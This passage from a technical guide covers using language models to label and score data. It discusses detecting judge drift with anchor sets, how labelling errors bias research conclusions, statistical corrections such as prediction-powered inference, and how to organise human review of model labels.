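A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores on the new items too. Li told the scoring model to give the top mark only to flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt, which cut average scores on the chatbot answers by up to 0.15. With W at 300 items, the method correctly reported "judge" in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly reported "system" in the other ten. With W at 50, it made 29 errors. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores by up to 0.23, the method was correct in all 120 runs with W at 300.

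Li had also made the chatbot's answers worse in half of those 120 runs. The count includes "judge" as a correct verdict in those runs, even though it doesn't report the problem with the chatbot. Anyone who receives this verdict still has to fix or replace the scoring model and then check the chatbot again.

The method worked much worse with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 items, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the scores by 0.25, the method with sparse anchors gave a "system" verdict in 98 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers, because the alarm on new items came hundreds of items before the alarm on the anchors. A team relying on those verdicts would have tried to fix the chatbot when the scoring model was at fault.

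A large project can still score anchors less often than every fifth item. The median delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 anchor scores. If 100 were also enough in a corpus of a million items, a project that scored one anchor per 100 items would get an alarm after about 10,000 items, or 1% of the corpus. It would make 10,000 extra requests, compared with 200,000 at one anchor per five items.

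### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Many teams use a simpler method and apply a z-test to the most recent anchor scores. This standard test checks whether an average differs from its baseline by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, a single z-test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Li repeated the test after every anchor score, as these teams do, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the drift-free runs on chatbot answers and 67% of those on summaries. The betting method raised a false alarm in 3% of the drift-free runs of each kind. When the scoring model did change, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms on the chatbot answers came before the change.

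Each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk also keeps growing when successive tests use recent anchors, but more slowly, because those tests share most of their data.

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. In one example, the two versions were identical, but the dashboard still showed a difference significant at the 95% level at one point. Anyone who stopped the test then would have reported a difference that did not exist. Checking continuously over 10,000 observations can more than double the false-alarm rate, and with no limit on the number of observations, a false alarm is certain.

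The betting method avoids this because its 10% limit covers all the checks together. A project that checks only at fixed times can instead choose the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With 12 monthly checks, each would need a significance level of about 0.4%, which makes each check less sensitive. Li also tried an older method, the Page–Hinkley test, with its threshold set on separate drift-free runs. On the chatbot answers, it gave false alarms in 8% of runs and caught the version change in only 8%.

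### How much can one check show?

Suppose a model labels 90% of 200 anchors correctly. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would typically vary between random samples of the same size, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

If a model's labels are 90% accurate, a check of 200 items has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 points. If the next check gives 87%, the three-point fall is within that margin, so this result alone can't establish that the model has got worse. Comparing two separate samples of 200 is even less precise because both figures are uncertain, which raises the standard error to 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall between two samples, a project would need about 1,800 human-labelled items in each.

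Labelling the same anchors both times removes much of this uncertainty. An item that the model gets right on both occasions, or wrong on both, contributes nothing to the difference, so only the items that changed matter. A fall from 180 correct labels to 174 could come about in several ways:

| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Standard error of the change | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
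|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 points | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 points | 11% |
| 18 | 12 | 2.7 points | 36% |

The last column is calculated as if changes in either direction were equally likely. Accuracy falls by three points in every row, but only the first row is reasonably strong evidence that the model has become less accurate.

In the third row, the model's labels for 30 of the 200 anchors changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the old version almost always repeats its own labels, this many changes mean that the model itself has changed, even though its accuracy may be no worse. An average would largely hide this, and so would Li's gap for a yes-or-no label if new false positives and new false negatives cancelled out. Projects should therefore keep the model's earlier label for every anchor and count the changes as well as tracking the average.

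Sunkavalli measured how well such comparisons detect changes in essay marks between five pairs of model versions. When both versions marked the same 20 essays, a standard test on the differences had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points on the 1,000-point scale, took about 100 essays. Tracking a form of kappa was less efficient. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting the largest change, 133 points, and it did not show whether the marks had gone up or down.

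### Frozen audit sets in strategy research

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, propose a simpler routine for researchers who label company documents. They recommend an audit set of about 100 items, of which 60% are clear examples, 30% are close to the boundary between categories and 10% are unusual. Nobody may edit the set after the study begins. The researchers store it with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file.

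The project runs the model on the audit set again whenever the provider, the model version or a setting changes, and perhaps every three months in a long study. It then compares kappa with the original value. If kappa has moved by less than 0.05, labelling continues. If it has moved by 0.05 to 0.10, the project investigates. If it has moved by 0.10 or more, labelling stops until the project has found the cause or gone back to the old configuration.

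The paper illustrates the routine with transcripts of company earnings calls. Kappa with the human labels falls from 0.61 in August 2025 to 0.58 in October and 0.53 in November. In a sample log, it falls from 0.68 to 0.52 after a switch to another model. These figures appear to be invented, because the paper does not describe collecting data for them, none of its experiments tests drift, and a very similar example in another appendix has 200 transcripts instead of 500. The thresholds are therefore best treated as rules of thumb.

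These thresholds are also strict for small audit sets. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that 30 to 50 items are enough to detect a change of 0.05 when there are only a few categories. But if there are two categories, equally common among the human labels, kappa is twice the accuracy, minus 1, so each extra error in a set of 50 lowers kappa by 0.04. Two extra errors would lead to an investigation and three would stop the project. With 100 items, three would lead to an investigation and five would stop the project. A model whose labels vary slightly between runs could cross these thresholds without having changed, so a project should run the original model on the audit set several times to see how much kappa varies before choosing a threshold.

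### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how the model has changed. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version with 48 anchors and about 200 requests before it scores anything important. If the new version gives more than half the anchors the same score, as the updated Mistral model would, the project should not use it. If the ranking of the anchors has changed more than it does between two runs of the old version, the project should keep the old version or rescore everything with the new one. If scores have only moved up or down together, the project can use the anchors to correct them.

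Sunkavalli tested a correction of this kind on the 133-point drop between two model versions. Adjusting each version's marks using human marks on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, and in 95% of simulated cases the remaining error was within 13 points. Individual essays still got wrong marks, because the correction shifts all of a version's marks together.

Anchors can also misstate the size of a change. Zhang and Yang chose a quarter of their anchors to be clearly sound and another quarter to be clearly flawed, and this mix affected the results. The Gemma update looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.11 on the larger pool of proposals. For an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the measured shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. An unusual set of anchors can still reveal that a model has changed, but a project should measure the correction on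 items that resemble the rest of its data.

### What a fixed set misses

Anchors cover rare categories poorly. If 1% of a corpus belongs to a category, a random set of 200 anchors will contain two examples on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Deliberately adding examples of rare categories helps, but the overall accuracy on the anchors then no longer represents accuracy on the corpus. Li also warns that the method pools anchors from all topics, which makes it less sensitive to a change that affects only one topic.

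The human labels can also go out of date. If a project revises its definition of a complaint, a model that follows the new definition will disagree with anchors labelled under the old one, and the disagreement will look like a change in the model. People then have to relabel the anchors, and the project has to calculate a new baseline.

A fixed set of anchors also cannot reveal that the world has changed. In the earlier example, 5,000 harmless items came to count as true cases. Anchors chosen before that change would include few or no such items, and any they did include would still have the old label. The detector would score as well on the anchors as before, even though its recall was much lower.

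Finding such changes requires people to label recent items. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix does this for a model that checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, with extra weight on newer titles, and the majority decides the reference label. An alert goes off if the model agrees with the majority much less than the individual raters do:

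model's score < raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The alert limit loosens when the raters disagree more, so a difficult week alone should not trigger an alert. Careless rating could also loosen the limit and hide a real decline in the model's performance. No alert went off during a five-week test, so nobody yet knows how well the alerts would catch real drift.

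Even without an alert, reviewers who read the texts repeatedly found explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing or oddly worded. They also found comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. Many of these problems did not affect the agreement scores, because the raters and the model applied the same incomplete rules. When a problem kept recurring, Kong and colleagues had experts revise the rules for both.

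## What do labelling errors do to the conclusions drawn from the data?

Researchers usually label a dataset to answer a question, such as whether one product draws more complaints than another or whether hostile posts have become more common. A model can label nearly every item correctly and still lead them to the wrong answer, because the answer depends on which items the model mislabels.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails about each of two products, and 200 of each thousand are complaints. An annotator model misses 10 of the complaints about product A and 60 of those about product B, perhaps because B's customers complain more politely. It makes no other errors, so 96.5% of its labels are correct.

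| | Emails | True complaints | Missed | Labelled as complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 190 (19%) |
| Product B | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 140 (14%) |

The labels show a gap of five percentage points that does not exist. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.3% of the time, so it would pass a standard significance test. The same errors can also hide a real gap. If customers had sent 250 complaints about product B and the model had missed 60 of them, both products would appear to have 190 complaints.

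measured difference = true difference + (net error in A − net error in B)

The net error is false positives minus misses, as a share of the group's items. Here it is −1 point for A and −6 points for B, which adds five points to the difference between them. Labelling more emails would make the result more misleading, because the margin of error would shrink while the false gap stayed at five points.

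Labelling errors distort a comparison between two groups less when they are equally common in both. If a model gets a random 10% of labels wrong, true rates of 30% and 20% will be measured as 34% and 26%, on average. This shrinks the difference from ten points to eight, but if the true rates are the same, the errors don't create a difference on average.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to compare random labelling errors with errors that depend on whether a patient was treated. They estimated how much a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, where the true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 93.6% accurate gave 0.37, because they missed 25% of the side effects among treated patients and only 1% among the others. When most of the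 misses were in the untreated group instead, accuracy was 93.8% and the estimate was 1.43. That is only slightly further from the truth than 0.62, but random errors bias the estimate in a known direction, towards zero.

Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with labels from eight open-weight models. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, whose essays human graders had scored. The graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not produce the effect closest to 0.44.

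The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original labels, from online workers, indicated that it does. Labels from two of the eight models indicated the opposite. The workers' labels could also be wrong, but the models can't all be right, since pairs of labellers disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items.

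The direction of the error can depend on the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes some models that label harmful posts too leniently, which makes a platform look safer than it is, and others that label opinions as neutral too often, which makes the public look less divided.

### How often do conclusions change?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how labelling errors affect conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

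A false finding is a significant difference that the human labels do not show. A missed effect is a significant difference in the human labels that disappears with the model's, and a reversed effect is one that changes direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

overall risk = (false findings + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

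| Labels from | False findings | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about half. Random labels hid nearly every real difference but produced far fewer false findings than GPT-4o's labels did. This is because random errors are unrelated to the groups being compared and so rarely create a difference between them, while GPT-4o's errors evidently were related to the groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

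Some of these changes are less serious than they sound, because a result close to the usual 5% significance threshold can cross it when only a few labels differ. Labels from a second group of people would sometimes have had the same effect. The rate of false findings rose to nearly 70% for such borderline results, but false findings were still common among results further from the threshold. Baumann and colleagues had removed the items on which human labellers disagreed, so an ordinary dataset would contain harder cases.

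More accurate labels reduced wrong conclusions only modestly. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Close agreement among people did not predict fewer wrong conclusions. The researchers fitted a regression to find what did, and the largest factor was whether a real difference existed. The regression explained only 15% of the variation. Of that explained share, the task accounted for 21%, F1 for 8%, and the style of the prompt (with or without examples, brief or detailed) for under 1%. A better prompt may also help by raising F1, which is a separate factor in the regression.

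Despite the low figure for prompts, changing their wording could still change an individual result, as could changing the model. No style of prompt was reliably safe. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false finding. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one reversed it. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports only the most convenient one can therefore "prove" almost anything. The paper calls this hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of repeating an analysis until the result is significant.

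### Do newer models give better answers?

The models that Baumann and colleagues tested were in common use in 2025 but are now out of date. Two smaller studies have since tested newer models, with mixed results.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared ten combinations of model and prompt on each of three political datasets, using models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. In the first dataset, the human labels showed that Republican legislators' tweets were uncivil less often than Democrats'. All ten combinations showed the opposite, and eight of those results were statistically significant. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on human labels, came close to the human result.

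On the other two datasets, about threats in news articles and attacks in campaign advertisements, labels from the best newer models gave nearly the same result as human labels, while those from some other models exaggerated the effect. The researchers could tell which models to trust only because people had labelled all the data.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used two tasks with no true effect. In one, 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026 labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not. None should have been AI-written, since chatbots were not yet widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written when given the reviews one at a time, but 13 when given them in batches of ten. The five newest models never labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written with any prompt or setting.

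In the other task, the models compared food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should pick the second day about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted 53% or more as a false effect, but a coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. By their calculation, a significant result needs 59%, which only two of 184 usable results reached. They also shuffled the two days, which left little for the models' errors to correlate with. The task is therefore a weak test of the uneven errors seen with the legislators' tweets.

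Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan in advance, then run them on the next suitable model to be released. In the peer-review task, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared with the next model. In the diary task, 32 of 44 did, which is about what chance would produce. Committing to a plan and a future model makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it does not correct errors that many models share.

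### Correcting a total with a random sample

A more direct remedy is to have people label a random sample and use it to estimate the model's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general version of this method, which builds on older techniques from survey research. The reasoning starts from an identity that holds for any corpus:

human average = model average + average of (human label − model label)

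The model average can be calculated exactly because the model has labelled everything. The second term can't be, because people have not read the whole corpus, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it, however bad the model is.

Suppose an annotator model labels 12% of 100,000 items as positive, and people check a random 1,000 of them.

| | Model: positive | Model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
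| Human: positive | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Human: negative | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The human label minus the model's is −1 for each of the 40 false positives, +1 for each of the 10 misses and 0 for the other 950 items. The average is −30 / 1,000, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%. Its standard error is:

√(variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N)

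= √(0.0491 / 1,000 + 0.1056 / 100,000) = 0.7 percentage points

Here n is the number of checked items and N is the number the model labelled. The human labels alone also give 9%, but with a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000), or 0.9 points. To match the precision of the corrected estimate without the model, people would have to label about 1,630 items instead of 1,000.

The model's uncorrected labels would give an estimate of 12%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. The interval would look very precise but would be far from 9%.

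Replacing the model's labels with human labels for the 1,000 checked items would barely help. It would reduce the positives from 12,000 to 11,970 and the estimate from 12% to 11.97%. The errors in the 99,000 unchecked items would remain, and the correction is meant to use the checked items as evidence about those errors.

The sample also has to include items that the model labelled negative. If people checked only the positives, they would find that a third were wrong and lower the estimate to 8%, without adding back the positives that the model had missed.

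### When the model's labels make the estimate worse

The correction removes bias even when the model is poor, but it does not always make the estimate more precise. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions may fail to improve precision or even reduce it. This risk is especially high for rare categories.

In the earlier million-item corpus, only 1% of the items were true cases. With 1,000 checked items, estimating the prevalence from the human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the detector's total would give a standard error of 0.54 points, because the detector makes about three errors for every true case and its errors are therefore harder to estimate than the number of cases.

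A weight on the model's labels can prevent this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

estimate = weight × model average + average of (human label − weight × model label)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. With a well-chosen weight, the variance is no higher than with the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between human and model labels.

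In the example with 100,000 items, R² is 0.55, so with the best weight, about 0.65, some 450 human labels would be as informative as 1,000 without the model. For the rare-case detector, R² is 0.22 and the best weight is about 0.24, so the project would still need 78% as many human labels as it would without the model. A small pilot sample can give a rough estimate of R² before anyone pays for the full run.

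Storing the model's probabilities as well as its labels can also help. If a project stores only "complaint", it loses the distinction between a 51% and a 99% probability. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full probabilities makes corrected regressions more efficient.

### Correcting comparisons between groups

Most studies need more than a total because they compare groups or use regression to relate labels to several characteristics at once. A single correction for the whole corpus would leave the false gap between products A and B in place. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that solves this problem, called design-based supervised learning. In one of the paper's simulations, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

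Their method gives every item a corrected value, which the researcher then uses in the regression instead of a label:

corrected value = prediction + (checked / probability of checking) × (human label − prediction)

"Checked" is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise. An unchecked item therefore keeps its prediction, while a checked item gets an adjustment that is scaled up to represent the unchecked items too. If people check a random 1% of the corpus, a missed case has a corrected value of 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100, and a false positive has 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99.

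These values make no sense for individual items, but their averages are right. In the corpus of 100,000 items, the 10 misses add 1,000 to the total and the 40 false positives subtract 4,000. The total falls from 12,000 to 9,000, which is 9% of the corpus, as before.

The prediction can be the language model's raw label or the output of a second, statistical model. Egami and colleagues train this second model on the checked items to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information about the text. They divide the items into five parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no item's own human label influences its prediction.

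Each group's estimate is adjusted for the errors found in that group. If people checked 200 random emails about each product, they would find on average two misses for A and 12 for B, which would raise A's estimate by one point and B's by six, to 20% each. The same approach works for periods of time. If a provider updates the model halfway through a project, an anchor set can reveal the change, but correcting for it requires separate random samples of the corpus from before and after the update.

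The method requires every item to have a known, nonzero probability of being checked. People can check some kinds of item more often than others, as long as the formula uses the right probabilities. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that checking whichever texts are newest or easiest breaks the correction, because nobody knows how likely each text was to be chosen.

Egami and colleagues tried the method on 18 datasets with models that are now old. On 500 texts about misinformation, the language model was right 78% of the time, and the share of misinformation estimated from its raw labels was nine points off. With 100 human labels, the method removed nearly all of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the correct share 96% of the time. The method's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was right only 57% of the time,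 the method's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the model's labels added almost nothing.

The method corrects estimates but leaves the false positives in the dataset, as Zhao and colleagues' subtraction does. It also assumes the human labels are right, so an error that reviewers share with the model would remain in the estimate.

### What the correction costs

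Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. When there was no real difference to find, replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without further correction, led to false findings in 30% to 38% of cases. With only 100 human labels, the rate was about 10%, lower than with the uncorrected mixtures even when those contained thousands more labels.

Statistical corrections also reduced false findings. One method, which directs people towards items that the model is likely to get wrong, reached the intended rate of 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections missed more real effects than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. This comparison overstates the mixtures' advantage, which comes partly from margins of error that are too small. When the margin is calculated correctly, a small sample often cannot detect a modest difference.

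With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the models, including the corrections. In theory, a well-weighted correction should do at least as well as the human labels it contains. But the theory applies to large samples, and none of these datasets had more than 10,000 items after sampling, so the models could add information from relatively few items that humans had not labelled. Some tasks were also very hard for the models.

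Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a similar problem with newer models. When they simulated a researcher who hand-labels 10% of the legislators' tweets, the human labels alone gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide for the difference between the parties. Design-based supervised learning corrected the reversed sign, but its interval was 0.30 wide with the best language model and 0.46 with the worst. Combining three open-weight models gave an interval about as wide as the one from human labels alone, so the language models' labels added no precision for that question.

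The correction is worthwhile when the corpus is much larger than the number of items people can read and the model agrees closely with them. Otherwise, it may be better to analyse the human sample on its own. Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone, or a correction, when a false finding would do the most harm. They suggest an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels when missing an effect is worse, but these mixtures often led to false findings, so their results are better treated as hypotheses to test again.

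### Deciding what to check and when to stop

These methods usually assume that the project chooses its human sample in advance. Checking the most informative items, or stopping once the estimate is precise enough, could save work, but both can distort the result if done naively. A sample of difficult items does not represent the corpus, and repeatedly checking whether the interval is narrow enough creates the same problem as repeatedly testing for drift.

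*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safe way to combine language model labels with human checks. Items arrive one at a time, and one or more language models label each one. A program then sets the probability that a person will check the item and randomly decides whether to send it, using that probability. Every item has at least a small probability of being checked, and the average probability has to stay within a budget.

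The program makes the probability of sending an item to a person proportional to how uncertain the human label is, given the models' answers. For a yes-or-no label, the measure of uncertainty is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that a person would say yes. This is 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 98%, so the program would send an item with p at 50% to a person about 3.6 times as often as one with p at 98%. The program learns these probabilities from earlier human labels. In the experiments, it checked items at an equal rate until it had at least 30 labels.

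To keep the estimate unbiased, each human label counts in inverse proportion to the probability that its item was chosen for human checking. A label counts 20 times if that probability was 5%, and twice if it was 50%. The models' answers reduce the random variation that these weights cause, much as the predictions do in Egami and colleagues' formula.

The stopping rule uses the same betting approach as the drift test on anchor sets, with a separate gambler betting against each possible value of the average. The 95% confidence interval contains every value whose gambler has not reached 20 times their starting money. Bets against the true value are fair, so the gambler making them has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that amount. The project team can therefore check the interval after every label and stop once it is narrow enough.

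Gao and colleagues tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. But an ordinary random sample, with its size fixed in advance, needs at most about 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width. Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels, and a project that can choose its sample size beforehand may not need that option.

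The guarantee also assumes that the items and labels come from a population that does not change. If customers start complaining more halfway through, there is no single true average to estimate, and the project needs a new estimate for the later period.

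## How is human review organised to remove false positives and correct categories?

A statistical correction can fix a published percentage, but it leaves every wrong label in the dataset. A moderator who removes flagged posts, or a company that answers each complaint, needs the individual labels to be right. Reviewers can rarely read every item, so the project team has to choose which ones they check.

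### Which items should people read?

The detector in the earlier million-item corpus flagged 39,200 items, of which 9,500 were true cases. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly five working years, to read the whole corpus, but only about 330 hours to read the flagged items. Reading every flagged item carefully would remove the 29,700 false positives and raise precision from 24% to nearly 100%. Recall would stay at 95%, because reviewers would not see the 500 cases the detector missed.

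| Items people read | Errors they can correct | What the project learns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All that reviewers notice | The error rate |
| Every flagged item | False positives | Precision, but not recall |
| A random sample | Only those in the sample | The error rate of the whole dataset |
| A random sample from each category | Only those in the samples | The error rate of each category |
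| Items with low confidence, or on which models disagree | More per hour than in a random sample | Little about the items left out |
| A random sample of unflagged items | Very few | A limit on the number of missed cases |

A sample from each category is useful when some categories are rare. If a category makes up 0.5% of the labels, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five examples, too few to judge it by. Dunivin and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the same number of flagged passages in every category. To get an overall error rate from such samples, a project has to weight each category by its size:

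overall error rate = sum of (category's share of the dataset × category's error rate)

If one category has 90% of the labels and an error rate of 5%, and another has 10% of the labels and an error rate of 40%, the overall error rate is 8.5%. The simple average of the two rates, 22.5%, would be far too high.

Targeted queues find errors faster than random samples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 60 of those are among the 200 labels with the lowest confidence. Reviewers who read these 200 will correct 60 errors, while a random 200 would contain only about 20. But reviewers can't use the queue's 30% error rate to work out the rate for the whole dataset, which is 10%, or for the 800 unread labels, which is 5%. A random sample of 200, taken before any repairs, would estimate the 10% to within about four points. To measure the dataset's quality after the repairs, people have to read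 a random sample of the 800 labels outside the queue.

### Confidence under the wrong definition

Sending low-confidence labels to human reviewers works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether this holds when the prompt contains the wrong definition. Nine models labelled 1,000 posts from each of five datasets of online abuse and gave every label a confidence score from 0 to 100. Some prompts contained the dataset's own definition, and others a definition of a related concept. The difference matters because, as the researchers explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), "you are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game without being hate speech, which has to target a protected group.

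| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed from a prompt with no definition | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from a Twitter dataset | 78.5% | 23.1% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from a Fox News dataset | 82.6% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| Toxicity in gaming | 76.4% | 13.3% | 88.5% |

The Twitter definition changed twice as many labels as the correct definition did, but average confidence was identical. The models labelled too few posts as abusive under narrow definitions and too many under broad ones. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter one. Confidence reflects how well a post fits the instructions the model received, not whether those instructions match what the project means. If a codebook defines a category badly, errors may occur throughout the category,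 and few of them will reach a review queue for low-confidence labels.

A better prompt often fails to remove confident errors. When Casanova and colleagues added definitions, examples or both to the prompt, the models corrected 34.8% of the mistakes they had made without them, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. People have to relabel most of these confident errors, and random sampling is the dependable way to discover that they exist.

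Many of the items with very low confidence were single words from gaming chats, such as "noob", which nobody can classify without knowing what came before. Sending such an item to a reviewer is useful only if the reviewer gets more of the conversation than the model did.

The experiment used models from 2023 to 2025 and mostly yes-or-no decisions about abuse, so current models may behave differently on other tasks. One of the borrowed definitions scored slightly better than the datasets' own, which suggests that the original annotators did not follow their stated definitions exactly. How far confidence can be trusted also depends on the model. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models*, had models label wind turbine maintenance logs and found that the match between confidence and correctness varied widely, although they judged correctness against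 another model's labels.

### Adding disagreement between models

A project can also send people the items on which several models disagree. *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) combined this approach with the models' confidence scores. Four models from 2023 and 2024 rated the clarifying questions that a search engine shows after a vague query. The label most models chose became the draft, and an item went to a person if the models' average confidence was too low or their scores differed too much. The researchers set both limits using a random 10% of the items, which people had labelled.

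This cut the number of items for people to label by 24% to 45%, depending on the task, and the results agreed closely overall with the human labels. However, the researchers simulated the review by giving each queued item its existing human label, then compared the results with those same labels, so every queued item counted as correct.

The error rate is much higher when only the accepted items are counted. In the task of rating a question's overall quality from 1 to 5, the method accepted 26% of the models' labels without review, or about 270 of 1,034. The published counts show that 143 labels differed from the human ones, and all of them must be among those 270. More than half of the accepted labels were therefore wrong, though about four in five of these were off by only one point. Checking a random sample of the accepted items would have revealed this.

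The measure of disagreement may be partly responsible because it compares the models' confidence figures instead of their labels. If one model labels a question "bad" and another labels it "good", each with 90% confidence, they count as agreeing. Comparing the labels would catch that case but still miss mistakes that all the models share.

### Starting with the likeliest errors

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, the audit of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, tested a review queue based on a model's verdicts. Two reviewers trained in logic first checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. One sentence described a vacation as relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula reversed the condition, so that every relaxing vacation includes both.

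A model then labelled each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and proposed a replacement unless it chose "right". The researchers simulated a perfect reviewer who checked any malformed answers first, then the formulas labelled uncertain, then those labelled wrong, and finally those labelled right. With the best model, Gemma 4, the datasets reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. If the reviewer had read the original formulas in random order, reaching the same accuracy would have taken 76% of either dataset.

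The order of reading explains only part of this gain. A perfect reviewer who corrects five of the 100 MALLS items can raise accuracy from 58% to 63% at most. Most of the improvement came from the model's replacement formulas, which stay in the dataset unless the reviewer changes them. In a fairer comparison, formulas that the model wrote from scratch and that were reviewed in random order reached 90% accuracy after reviewing 61% of FOLIO or 29% of MALLS, so the queue still saved a lot of reading.

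Accepting replacements also creates errors. When the researchers applied the method to 213 correct formulas, it damaged up to 5% of them. A project that expects few errors should therefore use the model's verdicts to order the review queue and let people decide on each replacement.

Gemma wrongly rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas, which kept the review queue short. About half of all the formulas were judged correct, and more than 97% of those were correct. That is good enough for many purposes, but in a corpus of a million items, an error rate of even 2% in the unread half would leave 10,000 errors. The researchers also chose the order and the best prompts using the same items they used for the results, and they advise testing the method on a small calibration set before applying it to a new dataset or model.

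### What the unflagged items can hide

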